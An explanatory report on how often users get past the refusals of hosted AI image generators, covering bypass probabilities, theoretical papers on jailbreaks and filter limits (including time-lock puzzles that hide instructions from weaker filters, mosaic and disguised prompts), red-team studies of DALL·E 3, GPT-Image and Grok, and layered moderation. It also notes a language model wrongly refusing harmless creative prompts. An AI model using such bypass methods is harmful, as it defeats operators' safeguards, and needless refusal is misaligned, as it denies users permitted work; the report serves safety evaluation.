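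A reported average can mislead in the same way when some subjects are easier than others. If half of all users want pictures for which $r$ is 20% and the other half want pictures that the service always blocks, the average $r$ is 10%. The formula then predicts that 95% of users will succeed within 29 tries. The actual figure is about 50%, because almost everyone in the first group succeeds and nobody in the second does.

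Some refusals disappear when the user tries again, while others persist. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools on the design of interactive stories, describes both kinds in response to harmless creative prompts. Four of the persistent refusals came from the language model Claude Fable 5, which wrongly classified the prompts as cyber content on several attempts. Repeated attempts may become more effective if the user learns from each failure, or less effective if earlier refusals remain in the conversation and make another refusal more likely.

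Account bans change the calculation by limiting the number of tries. Suppose the dog service closes an account after 20 blocked requests. With $r$ = 1%, the user has an 18% chance of obtaining a dog before the ban. Alternatively, the service might close the account with probability $q$ after each failed try. The chance that success comes before the ban is then

$$\frac{r}{r+(1-r)\,q}$$

For $r$ = 1% and $q$ = 5%, this is about 17%, no matter how long the user keeps trying. For $r$ = 10% and the same $q$, it is 69%, so bans offer much less protection when the filter is weak. The user could also open more accounts. At 17% per account, it would take 17 accounts to reach a 95% chance, so the protection also depends on how hard new accounts are to get and whether the operator can link them. The operator must also avoid banning customers whose innocent requests keep setting off the filter.

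### Behaviours that keep a small probability

Three theoretical papers address whether better training or better filters could prevent refusals from being bypassed. All three are about language models, so their results apply only partly to image generators.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, consider a model that its developers have trained to behave well but that still has some probability of behaving badly. They describe it as a mixture of two sources of text:

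$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

Here $\mathbb{P}_-$ is a component that shows the unwanted behaviour, $\mathbb{P}_+$ is a well-behaved component, and $\alpha$ is now the share of the bad component before the user types anything. In the dog service, $\mathbb{P}_-$ might correspond to text in which an assistant describes dogs for the image model, and $\mathbb{P}_+$ to text in which it apologises. Safety training makes $\alpha$ very small but not zero.

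A prompt changes the balance between the components. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the bad component after a prompt $s$ are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}$$

If the prompt is much more typical of $\mathbb{P}_-$ than of $\mathbb{P}_+$, the model's response will come mostly from $\mathbb{P}_-$. Wolf and colleagues assume that the two components remain distinguishable, meaning that each further sentence drawn from $\mathbb{P}_-$ increases the logarithm of the odds of $\mathbb{P}_-$ over $\mathbb{P}_+$ by more than some fixed amount $\beta$ on average. They also score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and assume that the average score of $\mathbb{P}_-$ is no higher than some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt.

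Under these assumptions, they prove that some prompt brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, for any small margin $\epsilon$. The number of sentences it needs is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

For example, let $\alpha$ be one in a million, $\beta$ = 5 and $\epsilon$ = 0.01. The formula gives (13.8 + 4.6 + 1.4) / 5, or about four sentences. If further training made the bad component a thousand times rarer, the result would rise only to 5.3, because it depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$. Each sentence multiplies the odds, so a few sentences can offset a very small starting probability.

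Several common precautions increase the prompt length needed for a bypass but don't rule one out. If the operator begins with written instructions, the length needed grows in proportion to theirs. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for $\mathbb{P}_+$, so the user needs more text to outweigh them. If the operator generates many responses and delivers the best, the bound on prompt length grows only with the logarithm of their number. With $\beta$ = 5, choosing the best of 100 responses adds less than one sentence.

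The paper's abstract applies the result to any behaviour that has a finite probability within the framework, but the theorem assumes more than that. A model could have a small chance of describing a dog without containing a separate component that keeps describing dogs whatever the context. If no such component exists, or if the difference between the components fades as the text gets longer, the bound may not hold. If training removed the behaviour altogether, $\alpha$ would be zero and the theorem would not apply.

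The proof also takes its prompt from $\mathbb{P}_-$, which no user can separate from the rest of the model. In their experiments, Wolf and colleagues instead used a second model that they had trained to show the unwanted behaviour. For Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weights language model, they estimated that changing a behaviour related to agreeableness would take about three sentences. The model's behaviour changed at roughly that length, and a preset instruction delayed the change by about one sentence. This is good evidence for the mechanism in one family of models, but the researchers had access to the weights, and no separate filter inspected the prompts.

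For image generators, the result fits best where a language model decides whether to pass a request to the image generator. It may also apply to a model that generates text and images as one sequence, although Wolf and colleagues assign scores only to sentences. It does not transfer directly to a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion. The proof needs a model that assigns probabilities to the prompt as well as the response, since the prompt's probability under each component changes the odds. A diffusion model takes the encoded request as given and predicts only the noise in the picture. The theorem also does not cover filters outside the model, which the other two papers address.

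### Disguised meaning and harmless parts

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish syntactic filters, which check for fixed patterns such as words from a list, from semantic filters, which check meaning. The dog service would need a semantic filter to block every description of a dog, but Glukhov and colleagues argue that no semantic filter on a model's output can be fully reliable.

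Glukhov and colleagues base one of their arguments on Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. It states that no general procedure can determine from a program's text whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A filter therefore can't reliably decide which programs a language model should be allowed to write. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, or to real outputs, which have limited length. It also has little bearing on still pictures, because they are not programs.

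Glukhov and colleagues' second argument does cover outputs of limited length. Suppose a model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer, and the user knows how to reverse it. They require the filter to block disguised versions of forbidden answers too, since the user can recover the originals. But for any permitted answer, some transformation would turn a forbidden answer into that same text. If the filter cannot identify which transformation the user has in mind, it cannot determine whether the text is harmless, so it would have to permit everything or nothing.

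In the dog service, this would mean a picture of an empty sofa that the customer can convert into a picture of a dog. The argument works only if the generator can first turn the dog picture into the sofa picture, but diffusion models learn to produce recognisable pictures, not to hide one picture inside another on instruction. Glukhov and colleagues note that even language models may not meet this assumption, though they expect models connected to other software to come closer. A simpler disguise might make the dog picture look like static, but the operator could block all such pictures, so the disguised picture would have to look like something the service normally delivers.

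In the third argument, a user asks for several harmless parts in separate conversations and then assembles them, so no request needs to be disguised. Each part is permitted, and a filter that examines one output at a time has no information about the others. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. A customer of the dog service might obtain pictures of a furry coat, a wet nose and an empty sofa, then combine them in an image editor. The user does the composition here, rather than the model as in the previous section, so the service never produces the forbidden picture.

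This argument applies fairly well to images, but the user must do much of the work. They must know which parts to request, obtain pieces that match in lighting and angle, and have the skill to join them convincingly. Glukhov and colleagues likewise point out that the user must already know how the parts fit together, and that in some cases this means already knowing the forbidden answer.

In the most extreme version, a service permits only two outputs, and the user treats them as 0 and 1 to extract a forbidden answer one bit at a time. An uncompressed colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about 25 million bits, so extracting one would take about 25 million requests. This method shows that almost no filter is perfect in principle, but an operator would have plenty of time to notice the requests.

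Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem. Security engineers assume that some attacks will succeed, and they limit the damage by controlling access and monitoring users. Such measures can take a whole series of requests into account, which a filter on single outputs cannot do.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A prompt filter has to run on every request, so operators usually want it to be faster and use less computing power than the model behind it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones.

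The proof uses *time-lock puzzles*, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. In the puzzle that Ball and colleagues use, the solver has to compute

$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n$$

where $r$ is now a random whole number, $n$ is the product of two large primes, and "mod $n$" means the remainder after division by $n$. The solver starts with $r$, squares it, takes the remainder, and repeats this $t$ times. Cryptographers believe that there is no shortcut for anyone who does not know the two primes, and that additional computers do not help, because each step needs the result of the one before.

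The person who sets the puzzle has a shortcut because they know the primes. In a small example with $r$ = 2, $t$ = 10 and $n$ = 35, the solver squares ten times and gets 16. The setter knows that 35 = 5 × 7 and computes (5 − 1) × (7 − 1) = 24. The exponent $2^{10}$ is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 24. So the setter only needs $2^{16}$, which takes four squarings and gives the same answer. With very large numbers, the setter can create the puzzle in seconds and choose how long it takes to solve.

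Ball and colleagues use the solution to a puzzle as a key to encrypt a harmful instruction. They then hide the puzzle and the encrypted instruction in the random choices made in writing an ordinary-looking prompt. The specially constructed model recovers those choices, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A faster filter cannot solve the puzzle in time or even detect it. If the model and the malicious user share a secret key, or if the model has a public one, the result also holds for much more powerful filters.

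Ball and colleagues prove this for models built for the purpose, and they describe the models' behaviour as contrived. An ordinary image generator does not search requests for hidden puzzles, so the company that runs the dog service would be at risk from this construction only if someone had tampered with its model. They argue that artificial weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real ones, which is a reason for caution but not evidence about any particular product.

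The broader idea does apply to images. An unusual description gets through if the generator can interpret it and the filter cannot. But in an older system, the filter may understand more than the generator, for example if a large language model checks requests for a generator with a fairly small text encoder. When the generator is a large multimodal model, a filter that is cheap to run is more likely to understand less than the generator does. The operator could use an equally capable filter at greater expense, but Ball and colleagues ask who would then ensure that the filter behaves as intended.

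They also prove a limit on output filters. For any language model, they construct a second model and a standard of harm. The second model's outputs are harmful by that standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. However, the standard is part of the construction, and the filter has no access to it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that the filter must lack this access because any program that could compute the standard would itself be a filter.

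Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to judge. It is usually easy to judge for the dog service, because people can identify a dog by looking at the picture, and a classifier can learn to do much the same. Other rules depend on facts outside the picture. Cheng and colleagues found that in categories such as privacy and discrimination, an image may appear harmless unless the evaluator also has the prompt. An image of a politician at a meeting may be misleading only because the meeting never took place. Such pictures fit the theorem's assumptions better than pictures of dogs do, although the theorem does not prove that filters must fail on them.

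*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) responds to such results by combining the probabilities that several models assign to an output, without inspecting the output. The paper does not offer a way to train a safe model. If every model in the group had learned to draw dogs, the combined system could still draw them.

### Why a possible bypass may still be expensive

Each of the three papers proves that, under its assumptions, some way around a safeguard exists. A user still has to find it, and none of the proofs gives the success rate per try, $r$, for someone with an ordinary account on a real service. Suppose each try takes ten seconds and the tries are independent. A 95% chance of success then takes about 50 minutes (299 tries) if $r$ is 1%, and about 950 years if $r$ is one in a billion. Both rates are consistent with all three papers, so estimates of how much effort a bypass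 takes have to come from tests of actual services.

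## How often do users get past the refusals of hosted services?

There is little public evidence on how often ordinary customers get past a refusal. OpenAI publishes failure rates for its image models, but it measures them with prompts designed to break its rules and warns that they do not represent normal use. Most other figures come from researchers who attack a service and report an *attack success rate*, the share of bypass attempts that succeed. This rate depends heavily on what the researchers count as an attempt and as a success.

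### How safeguards fail

A prompt filter fails when it doesn't detect a meaning that the generator responds to. A check that evaluates each message separately can miss a series of steps that look harmless individually but together produce a prohibited picture. If a service accepts image uploads, a user can leave part of the request out of the text and supply it in an image.

Researchers have found all of these failures in commercial products. The security company Malwarebytes describes a case from February 2026 in which small steps led ChatGPT to produce pictures that OpenAI forbids. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (2026) introduces a test of uploads to image-editing tools, with 1,054 images in 15 risk categories.

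Whether a request succeeds can depend heavily on how the filter interprets it. According to Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda* (2026), researchers wrote 240 prompts for misleading scenes with 36 public figures and submitted them to OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. None of the prompts got through in plain English. When the researchers disguised the same requests, up to 86% succeeded on one system, and 68% and 76% on the others. All three used the same image generator, so an inability to draw the scenes does not explain why the plain requests failed.

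The safeguard blocked every plain request, so a test using only those would have missed its failures. A cruder disguise succeeded less than 32% of the time on every system, so the success rate also depends on the attacker's skill.

### What counts as a success?

The most careful recent measurement is RISE, a White Circle study from September 2026. Kharlapenko and colleagues used an automated attack on DALL·E 3, Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2. They mainly tested for female nudity, because all the services prohibit it and people agree fairly well on what it is. They requested three pictures for each prompt and counted the prompt as successful if at least one was explicit. Human reviewers confirmed success rates of up to 13.3% for DALL·E 3, 9.5% for Nano Banana 2 and 3.3% for GPT-Image-2.

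These rates are per prompt, and the rates per picture are probably lower. If the three pictures succeed or fail independently, then by the formula for repeated tries, 13.3% per prompt corresponds to 4.7% per picture, and 3.3% to 1.1%. If the prompt alone decides the outcome, all three succeed or fail together, and the two rates are the same.

The choice of unit can make a much bigger difference. Suppose a researcher tests the dog service with ten scenes, such as a dog on a sofa or a dog in a park. She writes ten prompts for each scene and requests three pictures per prompt. For each scene, only one of the 30 pictures shows a dog. She could correctly report a success rate of 3.3% (10 of 300 pictures), 10% (10 of 100 prompts) or 100% (10 of 10 scenes). A reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which unit she used.

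The rate also depends on how much the attacker has already learned about a service. On DALL·E 3, the confirmed rate was 5.2% in the first stage of the attack, which used 2,500 image requests. It rose to 13.3% in a second stage of 1,500 requests, which focused on what had worked best in the first. The published maximum is therefore the rate for an attacker who has already practised on the service. The second stage used three pictures per prompt, so it tested at most 500 prompts. For GPT-Image-2, 3.3% is about 16 successful prompts, and with so few, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 5% because of chance alone.

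### Errors in automatic judging

Attack studies produce thousands of pictures, so researchers usually have another model, the judge, flag those that break the rule. The judge's *precision* is the share of flagged pictures that really break the rule, and its *recall* is the share of rule-breaking pictures that it flags.

A judge that estimates the violation rate well on an unprotected model can greatly overestimate it on a well-protected one, where real violations may be so rare that the judge's false positives outnumber them. Suppose a judge correctly flags 90% of dog pictures and wrongly flags 5% of other pictures. If an unprotected generator produces 500 dogs in 1,000 pictures, the judge flags 450 of them and 25 other pictures, which gives a rate of 47.5%, close to the true 50%. If a well-protected service delivers only 10 dogs in 1,000 pictures, the judge flags 9 of them and about 50 other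 pictures, which gives 5.9%, almost six times the true 1%.

Kharlapenko and colleagues compared several judges with human labels on about 1,300 pictures. The table shows the results for nudity. NudeNet is a specialised detector, while InternVL2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are general models that process images and text. The researchers gave Gemini detailed criteria, which they had revised in pilot tests and then kept unchanged.

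| Judge | DALL·E 3: precision, recall | Nano Banana 2: precision, recall | GPT-Image-2: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 67%, 8% | 17%, 5% | 71%, 24% |
| InternVL2 | 35%, 79% | 29%, 95% | 33%, 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67%, 70% | 56%, 91% | 68%, 71% |

NudeNet missed most of the real violations. InternVL2 found most of them, but about two thirds of the pictures it flagged were not violations. These errors become more serious when an attack program uses one of these judges to decide which prompts to keep, because the program then counts a prompt as a successful bypass even if it reliably produces harmless pictures that the judge mistakes for violations.

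Gemini did better overall, but it was still wrong about at least three in ten of the pictures it flagged. On DALL·E 3, it counted 24.4% of the second-stage prompts as successful, but people confirmed only 13.3%, so the headline figure would have been nearly twice as high without the human check.

The human check has weaknesses too. Members of the research team, which had an interest in the attack succeeding, labelled the pictures. Their Fleiss' kappa for agreement on nudity was between 0.46 and 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They counted only explicit pictures, so an operator that also forbids borderline ones would find more violations. The researchers describe Gemini's score as a way to sort pictures for review. If people reviewed only the pictures Gemini flagged, they never saw the violations it missed, and the true rates are somewhat higher than the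 confirmed ones.

### Why earlier rates were so high

Kharlapenko and colleagues cite much higher published success rates on DALL·E 3, including 85.7% (Xu et al., 2025) and 31.3% (Cao et al., 2025). To find out why those rates were higher, they reran the methods and scored the resulting images twice, first with each method's usual judge and then with Gemini.

On the researchers' own test system, the method of Xu and colleagues succeeded on 55 of 75 prompts when scored by its usual judge, but on only 5 when scored by Gemini. With the method of Cao and colleagues on DALL·E 3, NudeNet counted 17 of 33 prompts as successful, while Gemini accepted 3 of 990 pictures. The paper reports this as a fall from 52% to 0.3%, but the first figure is a share of prompts and the second a share of pictures. The three pictures could have come from as many as three prompts, so the share of successful prompts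 fell from 52% to at most 9%, which is still a large drop.

The weak judges explain only part of the problem. When the researchers let the method of Cao and colleagues learn from the better judge, its success rate on DALL·E 3 rose from 0.3% of pictures to 1.7%. Most of its successful prompts repeated or slightly rearranged examples people had written beforehand. When the researchers replaced those examples with simpler ones, the method never succeeded.

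Other attacks worked on older open models and failed on hosted services. The researchers reproduced three of them in their original settings, with success rates within a few percentage points of the published ones. On DALL·E 3, the same three attacks produced no confirmed violation. Many of the models in older studies had no separate filters, and some, like the Stable Diffusion model that Cheng and colleagues tested, hardly refuse anything. A high success rate against such a model mostly measures what it can draw and is a poor guide to how well a hosted service would resist the same attack.

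The earlier figures may still have been accurate when published. Operators update their safeguards, and a prompt that worked on DALL·E 3 in 2024 may fail in 2026 because OpenAI has since blocked it. Kharlapenko and colleagues also describe their reproductions as best efforts, since some of the methods relied on private data or carefully selected prompts. They had a reason to want the older methods to look weaker than their own, although they improved some of those methods by supplying a better judge.

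### The effect of stricter moderation

Kharlapenko and colleagues isolated the moderation system's contribution by varying, in their FLUX.2 setup, the sexual-content score at which OpenAI's moderation blocks a finished picture.

At a lenient threshold of 0.85, two of the earlier methods produced violating pictures in 8.3% and 13.0% of attempts, even with the better judge guiding them. At a strict threshold of 0.05, both rates fell to 0%. Developing the attacks against the strict threshold from the start did not help, because the programs had almost no successes to learn from. The image model was the same throughout, so the decline was not due to a loss of ability.

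RISE still reached an attack success rate of 3.9% against the strict version, so a rate of 0% from one or two methods is weak evidence that a service can't be bypassed. The stricter setting would probably also block many harmless pictures, so an operator's published attack success rate is incomplete without the matching rate of mistaken refusals.

The experiment also means that a rate applies only to the configuration tested, including the moderation settings and the date. OpenAI offers developers more than one moderation level for GPT-Image-2, and the 3.3% applies to the stricter default. The same model could have a very different rate at another level.

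### Other prohibited content and other services

The widely quoted maximum of 13% applies only to nudity on three services. Kharlapenko and colleagues also tested four other categories, with these results:

| Category | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hateful or dehumanising content | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
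| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

Most of the figures outside the nudity row are estimates. For graphic violence on Nano Banana 2, Gemini classified 54.9% of prompts as successful, but in a human-labelled sample only about 38% of the pictures it flagged were real violations. The reported figure, 20.9%, is the product of the two. This may be too low, because the 38% applies to single pictures and each prompt yields three. If Gemini flagged all three, and each had an independent 38% chance of being a real violation, the chance that at least one was real would be 76%.

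People also agreed less about what belongs in these categories, with agreement ranging from 0.24 to 0.38, well below the figures for nudity. Their answers could depend on details such as whether a red liquid looked like blood. The researchers had to use a different language model to write the prompts for the DALL·E 3 violence and self-injury figures, so comparisons across a row are less reliable. Even so, people confirmed violations in every category on every service.

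GPT-Image-2 was the hardest of the three services to bypass for nudity, but had almost the highest bypass rate for hateful content. A single safety score for each service would hide this difference. Companies may have put more effort into detecting nudity, or nudity may be easier for a classifier to recognise. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

Confirmed rates also differ between hosted services. In the first stage alone, the rate for nudity was 40.1% on Leonardo.ai, another commercial image generator, and 1.5% on GPT-Image-2. The researchers left out Midjourney because it has no public programming interface suitable for such tests, so the results do not cover every major service.

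### Higher rates on newer models

After White Circle finished its tests, OpenAI and Google released new image models, and the firm repeated the attack on them. EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* gives a success rate of 20.7% for Nano Banana 2.1, up from 9.5% for its predecessor, and 7.8% for GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, up from 3.3% for GPT-Image-2. White Circle considers both new systems much easier to bypass than the old ones, according to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, which draws on reporting by Ars Technica. OpenAI and Google did not initially respond to Ars Technica's questions about the results.

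The September preprint does not cover the newer models, and neither news report states how many prompts White Circle used or how many pictures people checked. If the new tests were about as large as the old ones, chance alone is unlikely to explain increases this large.

The cause of the increase is unknown. According to Watson, White Circle suggests that more capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or that the developers may have put more work into capabilities than into safeguards. A change in the moderation systems could have had the same effect. White Circle may also have become better at attacking the models, since its preprint reports that lessons from one service can help in an attack on another. Unless the firm attacked the older models again with the same preparation, part of the increase could come from its own progress.

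White Circle is a security company, so alarming results are good for its business. Its founder, Denis Shilov, argues that governments should require independent evaluations because AI laboratories test their own products and set their own standards, according to Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos* (2026). White Circle plans to publish its attack system's code so developers can repeat the tests. It is withholding the successful prompts and the resulting pictures, which limits misuse but prevents outsiders from checking individual judgments.

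OpenAI's own test gave the opposite result. In its sexual category, violating pictures would have reached the user for 1.04% of prompts with Images 2.5 Flare and 0.52% with Images 2.5 Sunburst, compared with 2.07% for Images 2.0. These percentages would fit a set of 193 prompts, with two, one and four pictures getting through. OpenAI reports that the differences are not statistically significant, so the test is weak evidence that the new models are safer or that White Circle's finding is wrong.

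The two tests also measure different things. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts and an automatic judge. A fixed set makes it easier to compare two versions of a product, but it can't measure what happens when a user changes approach after a refusal. White Circle's attack adapted to each service and had three attempts per prompt. It also used the public programming interface, which may refuse less than a company's website, as it did for DALL·E 3. A new model could therefore do slightly better in OpenAI's test and considerably worse in White Circle's. According to Infobae, Kharlapenko points out that the field has no agreed minimum standard for such measurements.

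### Grok and plain requests

In December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X had the chatbot Grok turn photographs of real people into sexualised pictures. xAI, the company behind Grok, prohibited this in its policy, but its editing tool carried out many requests that stated plainly what the user wanted, so these users had little to bypass and needed no special skill.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which included children, according to *OpenAI and Google take steps to avoid abusive AI imagery*, a summary of news reports. Sexualised images aren't always explicit, so this total isn't comparable with White Circle's count of explicit nudity. The estimate also leaves out the requests that Grok refused, so it can't be used to calculate how often users get past refusals.

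Even if someone had measured an attack success rate, it would be of little use here, because it covers only attempts to bypass a safeguard, and many of these users asked for the images directly.

On 14 January, X's safety team restricted the editing feature, but paying users could still access the tool, according to the same summary. A payment requirement adds a cost and may help to identify users, but it does not separate forbidden requests from permitted ones. OpenAI and Google also strengthened their safeguards in response to the scandal.

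Even an imperfect refusal might have prevented many of these pictures. Infobae describes a Google study of internet users in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom. Among people who admitted to making nude pictures with AI, 20% had done so for fun or as a joke, and about a third said they were experimenting. People with such casual motives may well give up after a refusal, whereas White Circle's program continued through thousands of requests. The Google study also concluded that mandatory safeguards could deter some of this abuse.

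### ChatGPT and pictures that the prompt did not specify

In the ChatGPT case of June 2026, which involved a different weakness, the prompt did not name a subject. Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for ways around their rules, had slightly changed a widely shared prompt for humorous pictures. ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.4, produced pictures of severe injuries, some of them sexualised, according to the BBC report that MyJoyOnline published as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. The BBC saw some of the pictures, which showed computer-generated adults, and did not publish the prompt.

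A filter that recognised plain requests could have blocked many of the forbidden pictures Grok made, but it would have had little to detect in Mindgard's prompt, because the violent content was not in the user's words. Similarly, a request for a family picnic sometimes produces a dog that the user didn't mention, although Mindgard altered its prompt deliberately and the results were far worse.

Malwarebytes points out that neither OpenAI's checks on requests nor its check on the output stopped these pictures. The output check should have had a better chance, since it examines the finished picture. It may have failed to recognise the violence, or its rules may have allowed some of what it recognised. OpenAI's public statement does not make clear which. The low human agreement on graphic violence in White Circle's study suggests that even people find the boundary hard to define.

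Jim Nightingale, a researcher at Mindgard, believes that the pictures reflect OpenAI's training data. That is plausible, but the model could also have composed such scenes from film stills and news photographs. A few striking examples also don't show how often the prompt worked.

According to Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026), Mindgard reported the problem to OpenAI in May and received an automated reply. The researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got around the block. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company announced additional safeguards against this type of prompt and said it uses a combination of automated systems and human review. Mindgard found that further small changes to the prompt still produced disturbing pictures.

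OpenAI also said it had fixed an earlier weakness that let users put real people's faces into nude pictures, but Mindgard showed the BBC a new picture it had made by another route. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems, called the situation a "cat-and-mouse game", according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible*.

In July, Mindgard told Axios that the prompt also worked on Grok, which produced nude and violent pictures with little or no instruction about their content. Axios reviewed the prompt and described it as relatively simple in *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). X had restricted Grok's editing tool six months earlier, but that restriction dealt with people who openly asked for a forbidden picture, and Mindgard's prompt never explicitly asked for one.

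## How much do checks on the finished image and other added layers help?

An output classifier judges the finished picture, so disguising a request helps a user much less than it does against a prompt filter. To include the classifier in the earlier formula, let $m(x)$ be the chance that it misses a dog in a picture made from request $x$. The chance of receiving a dog in one try becomes

$$r(x) = d(x)\,\bigl(1-b(x)\bigr)\,m(x)$$

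The picnic request produced a dog 8% of the time and always passed the prompt filter. If the classifier misses 10% of dogs, the user receives a dog in 0.8% of tries. Assuming independent tries, the user needs 373 tries instead of 36 for a 95% chance of receiving at least one dog.

The wording of a prompt can still affect whether the image check catches the result, because it changes how the picture looks. A classifier trained on photographs may miss a dog in the style of a cave painting. But the request must get past both the prompt filter and the image check and still produce a recognisable dog, which is usually harder than getting past the prompt filter alone.

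### What output classifiers miss and wrongly block

An operator could use the three automatic judges from the White Circle study to block pictures. The table converts their precision and recall for nudity on GPT-Image-2 into picture counts for a sample with 100 real violations.

| Classifier | Violations blocked | Violations missed | Harmless pictures blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 24 | 76 | about 10 |
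| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71 | 29 | about 33 |
| InternVL2 | 95 | 5 | about 193 |

None of the three classifiers would be satisfactory alone, although the sample was unusual. The pictures came from a service whose own checks had already let them through, so the violations that are easiest to catch were probably missing. All three classifiers might find a larger share of the violations if they checked everything a generator draws. But violations were far more common in the sample than in ordinary use, because an attack program had been trying to produce nudity. In ordinary use, a much larger share of the blocked pictures would be blocked by mistake.

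Suppose 0.1% of the 4 billion images people make with OpenAI's products each week break a rule, and a classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The classifier would block 3.6 million violations and about 40 million harmless images a week. These rates are invented, but they show why an operator might accept more missed violations to reduce false alarms.

White Circle's reviewers often disagreed with one another about what to block, as did the classifiers in *No Safe Dose*. Better training can't settle these disagreements, so an operator has to write a precise rule before it can measure a classifier's accuracy. Some of the remaining errors will come from the rule itself.

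### Harms that depend on consent or identity

Some pictures break a rule because of facts that are not visible in them. For example, the European Union added a ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate imagery to its AI Act. The ban covers realistic pictures of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activity, unless the person has explicitly consented. A classifier that receives only the picture cannot tell whether the person consented.

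A classifier may also need the user's request to detect that a picture is supposed to show a particular person. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) explains that a name, a location or an online identifier can make someone identifiable, just as a face can.

For edited photographs, the classifier also needs the original. The EU ban does not apply to edits that leave the exposure of intimate parts and the nature of any sexual activity unchanged. It therefore covers removing a person's clothes but not changing the background of an existing nude photograph, even though the finished pictures could look much the same.

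People disagree about what is intimate. Soares describes concerns about AI-generated pictures of Muslim women without their hijabs, which some women may experience as a serious violation of privacy. The EU's definition covers only intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, so it excludes such pictures.

An operator can avoid having to judge consent by forbidding all nudity, as the three main services in White Circle's study do. This makes the classifier's task simpler, but it also blocks pictures that the EU rules allow, including nudes of people who don't exist and some medical images.

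### Two layers that each miss 10%

Most hosted services combine several checks so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose the dog service's prompt filter and output classifier each miss 10% of attempts to obtain a dog. If their errors are independent, 1% of attempts (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. If they miss exactly the same attempts, the second check adds nothing and 10% still get through.

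Between these cases, the share that gets through is

$$0.01 + 0.09\,\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two layers' errors, 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. A correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%. The share could also fall below 1% if one layer were especially good at the cases the other misses.

A prompt filter and an output classifier examine different things, which is a reason to expect a fairly low correlation between their errors. Two prompt filters trained on the same examples would probably share more errors, and so might the two checks that a single monitor makes in OpenAI's Images 2.5.

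The errors can be correlated even if the two layers work separately, because some attempts are difficult for both. Suppose that 80% of attempts are easy, and each layer misses 2% of them. The other 20% are hard, and each layer misses 42% of those. Each layer still misses 10% overall:

$$0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.42 = 0.10$$

If the two layers' errors are independent within each group, 0.04% of the easy attempts and 17.6% of the hard ones get past both layers, or 3.6% of all attempts.

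A user who discovers which attempts are hard can make only those and succeed 17.6% of the time. An operator who multiplied the two average rates would expect 1%. The second stage of White Circle's attack benefited from this kind of selection.

False alarms also add up. If each layer wrongly blocks 2% of the dog service's 9,800 harmless daily requests, one layer blocks 196 of them, and two layers with independent errors block 388.

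To find out whether a second layer is worth adding, the operator can run both layers on every test request, even those the first blocks. The important measurement is how many of the first layer's misses the second one catches. A second layer that catches 95% of all violations may still catch very few of those misses.

### What a developer's failure rate includes

OpenAI measured a failure rate of 1.72% for one version of Images 2.6. This rate covers the whole system, so it depends on how often the generator would have drawn a violating picture without any safeguards.

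If the generator alone would have produced violations for 40% of the requests, a final rate of 1.72% means that the safeguards stopped about 96% of them. If it would have done so for only 10%, the safeguards stopped about 83%. A developer that publishes the rate before and after each layer lets readers tell these cases apart and helps them judge what would happen if one layer failed or an updated generator became better at following unusual requests.

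White Circle's experiment with FLUX.2 isolated the effect of moderating the finished image. Stricter moderation completely stopped two older attacks, but not White Circle's own attack.

### Monitoring and suspending accounts

A hosted service can also suspend accounts that have many pictures blocked, but the limit has to allow for false alarms. Suppose each customer of the dog service makes 200 pictures a month, and the output classifier wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. The average innocent customer then has one picture blocked a month, but about 0.35% will have five or more blocked by chance. A limit of five a month would therefore suspend around 3,500 of every million innocent customers.

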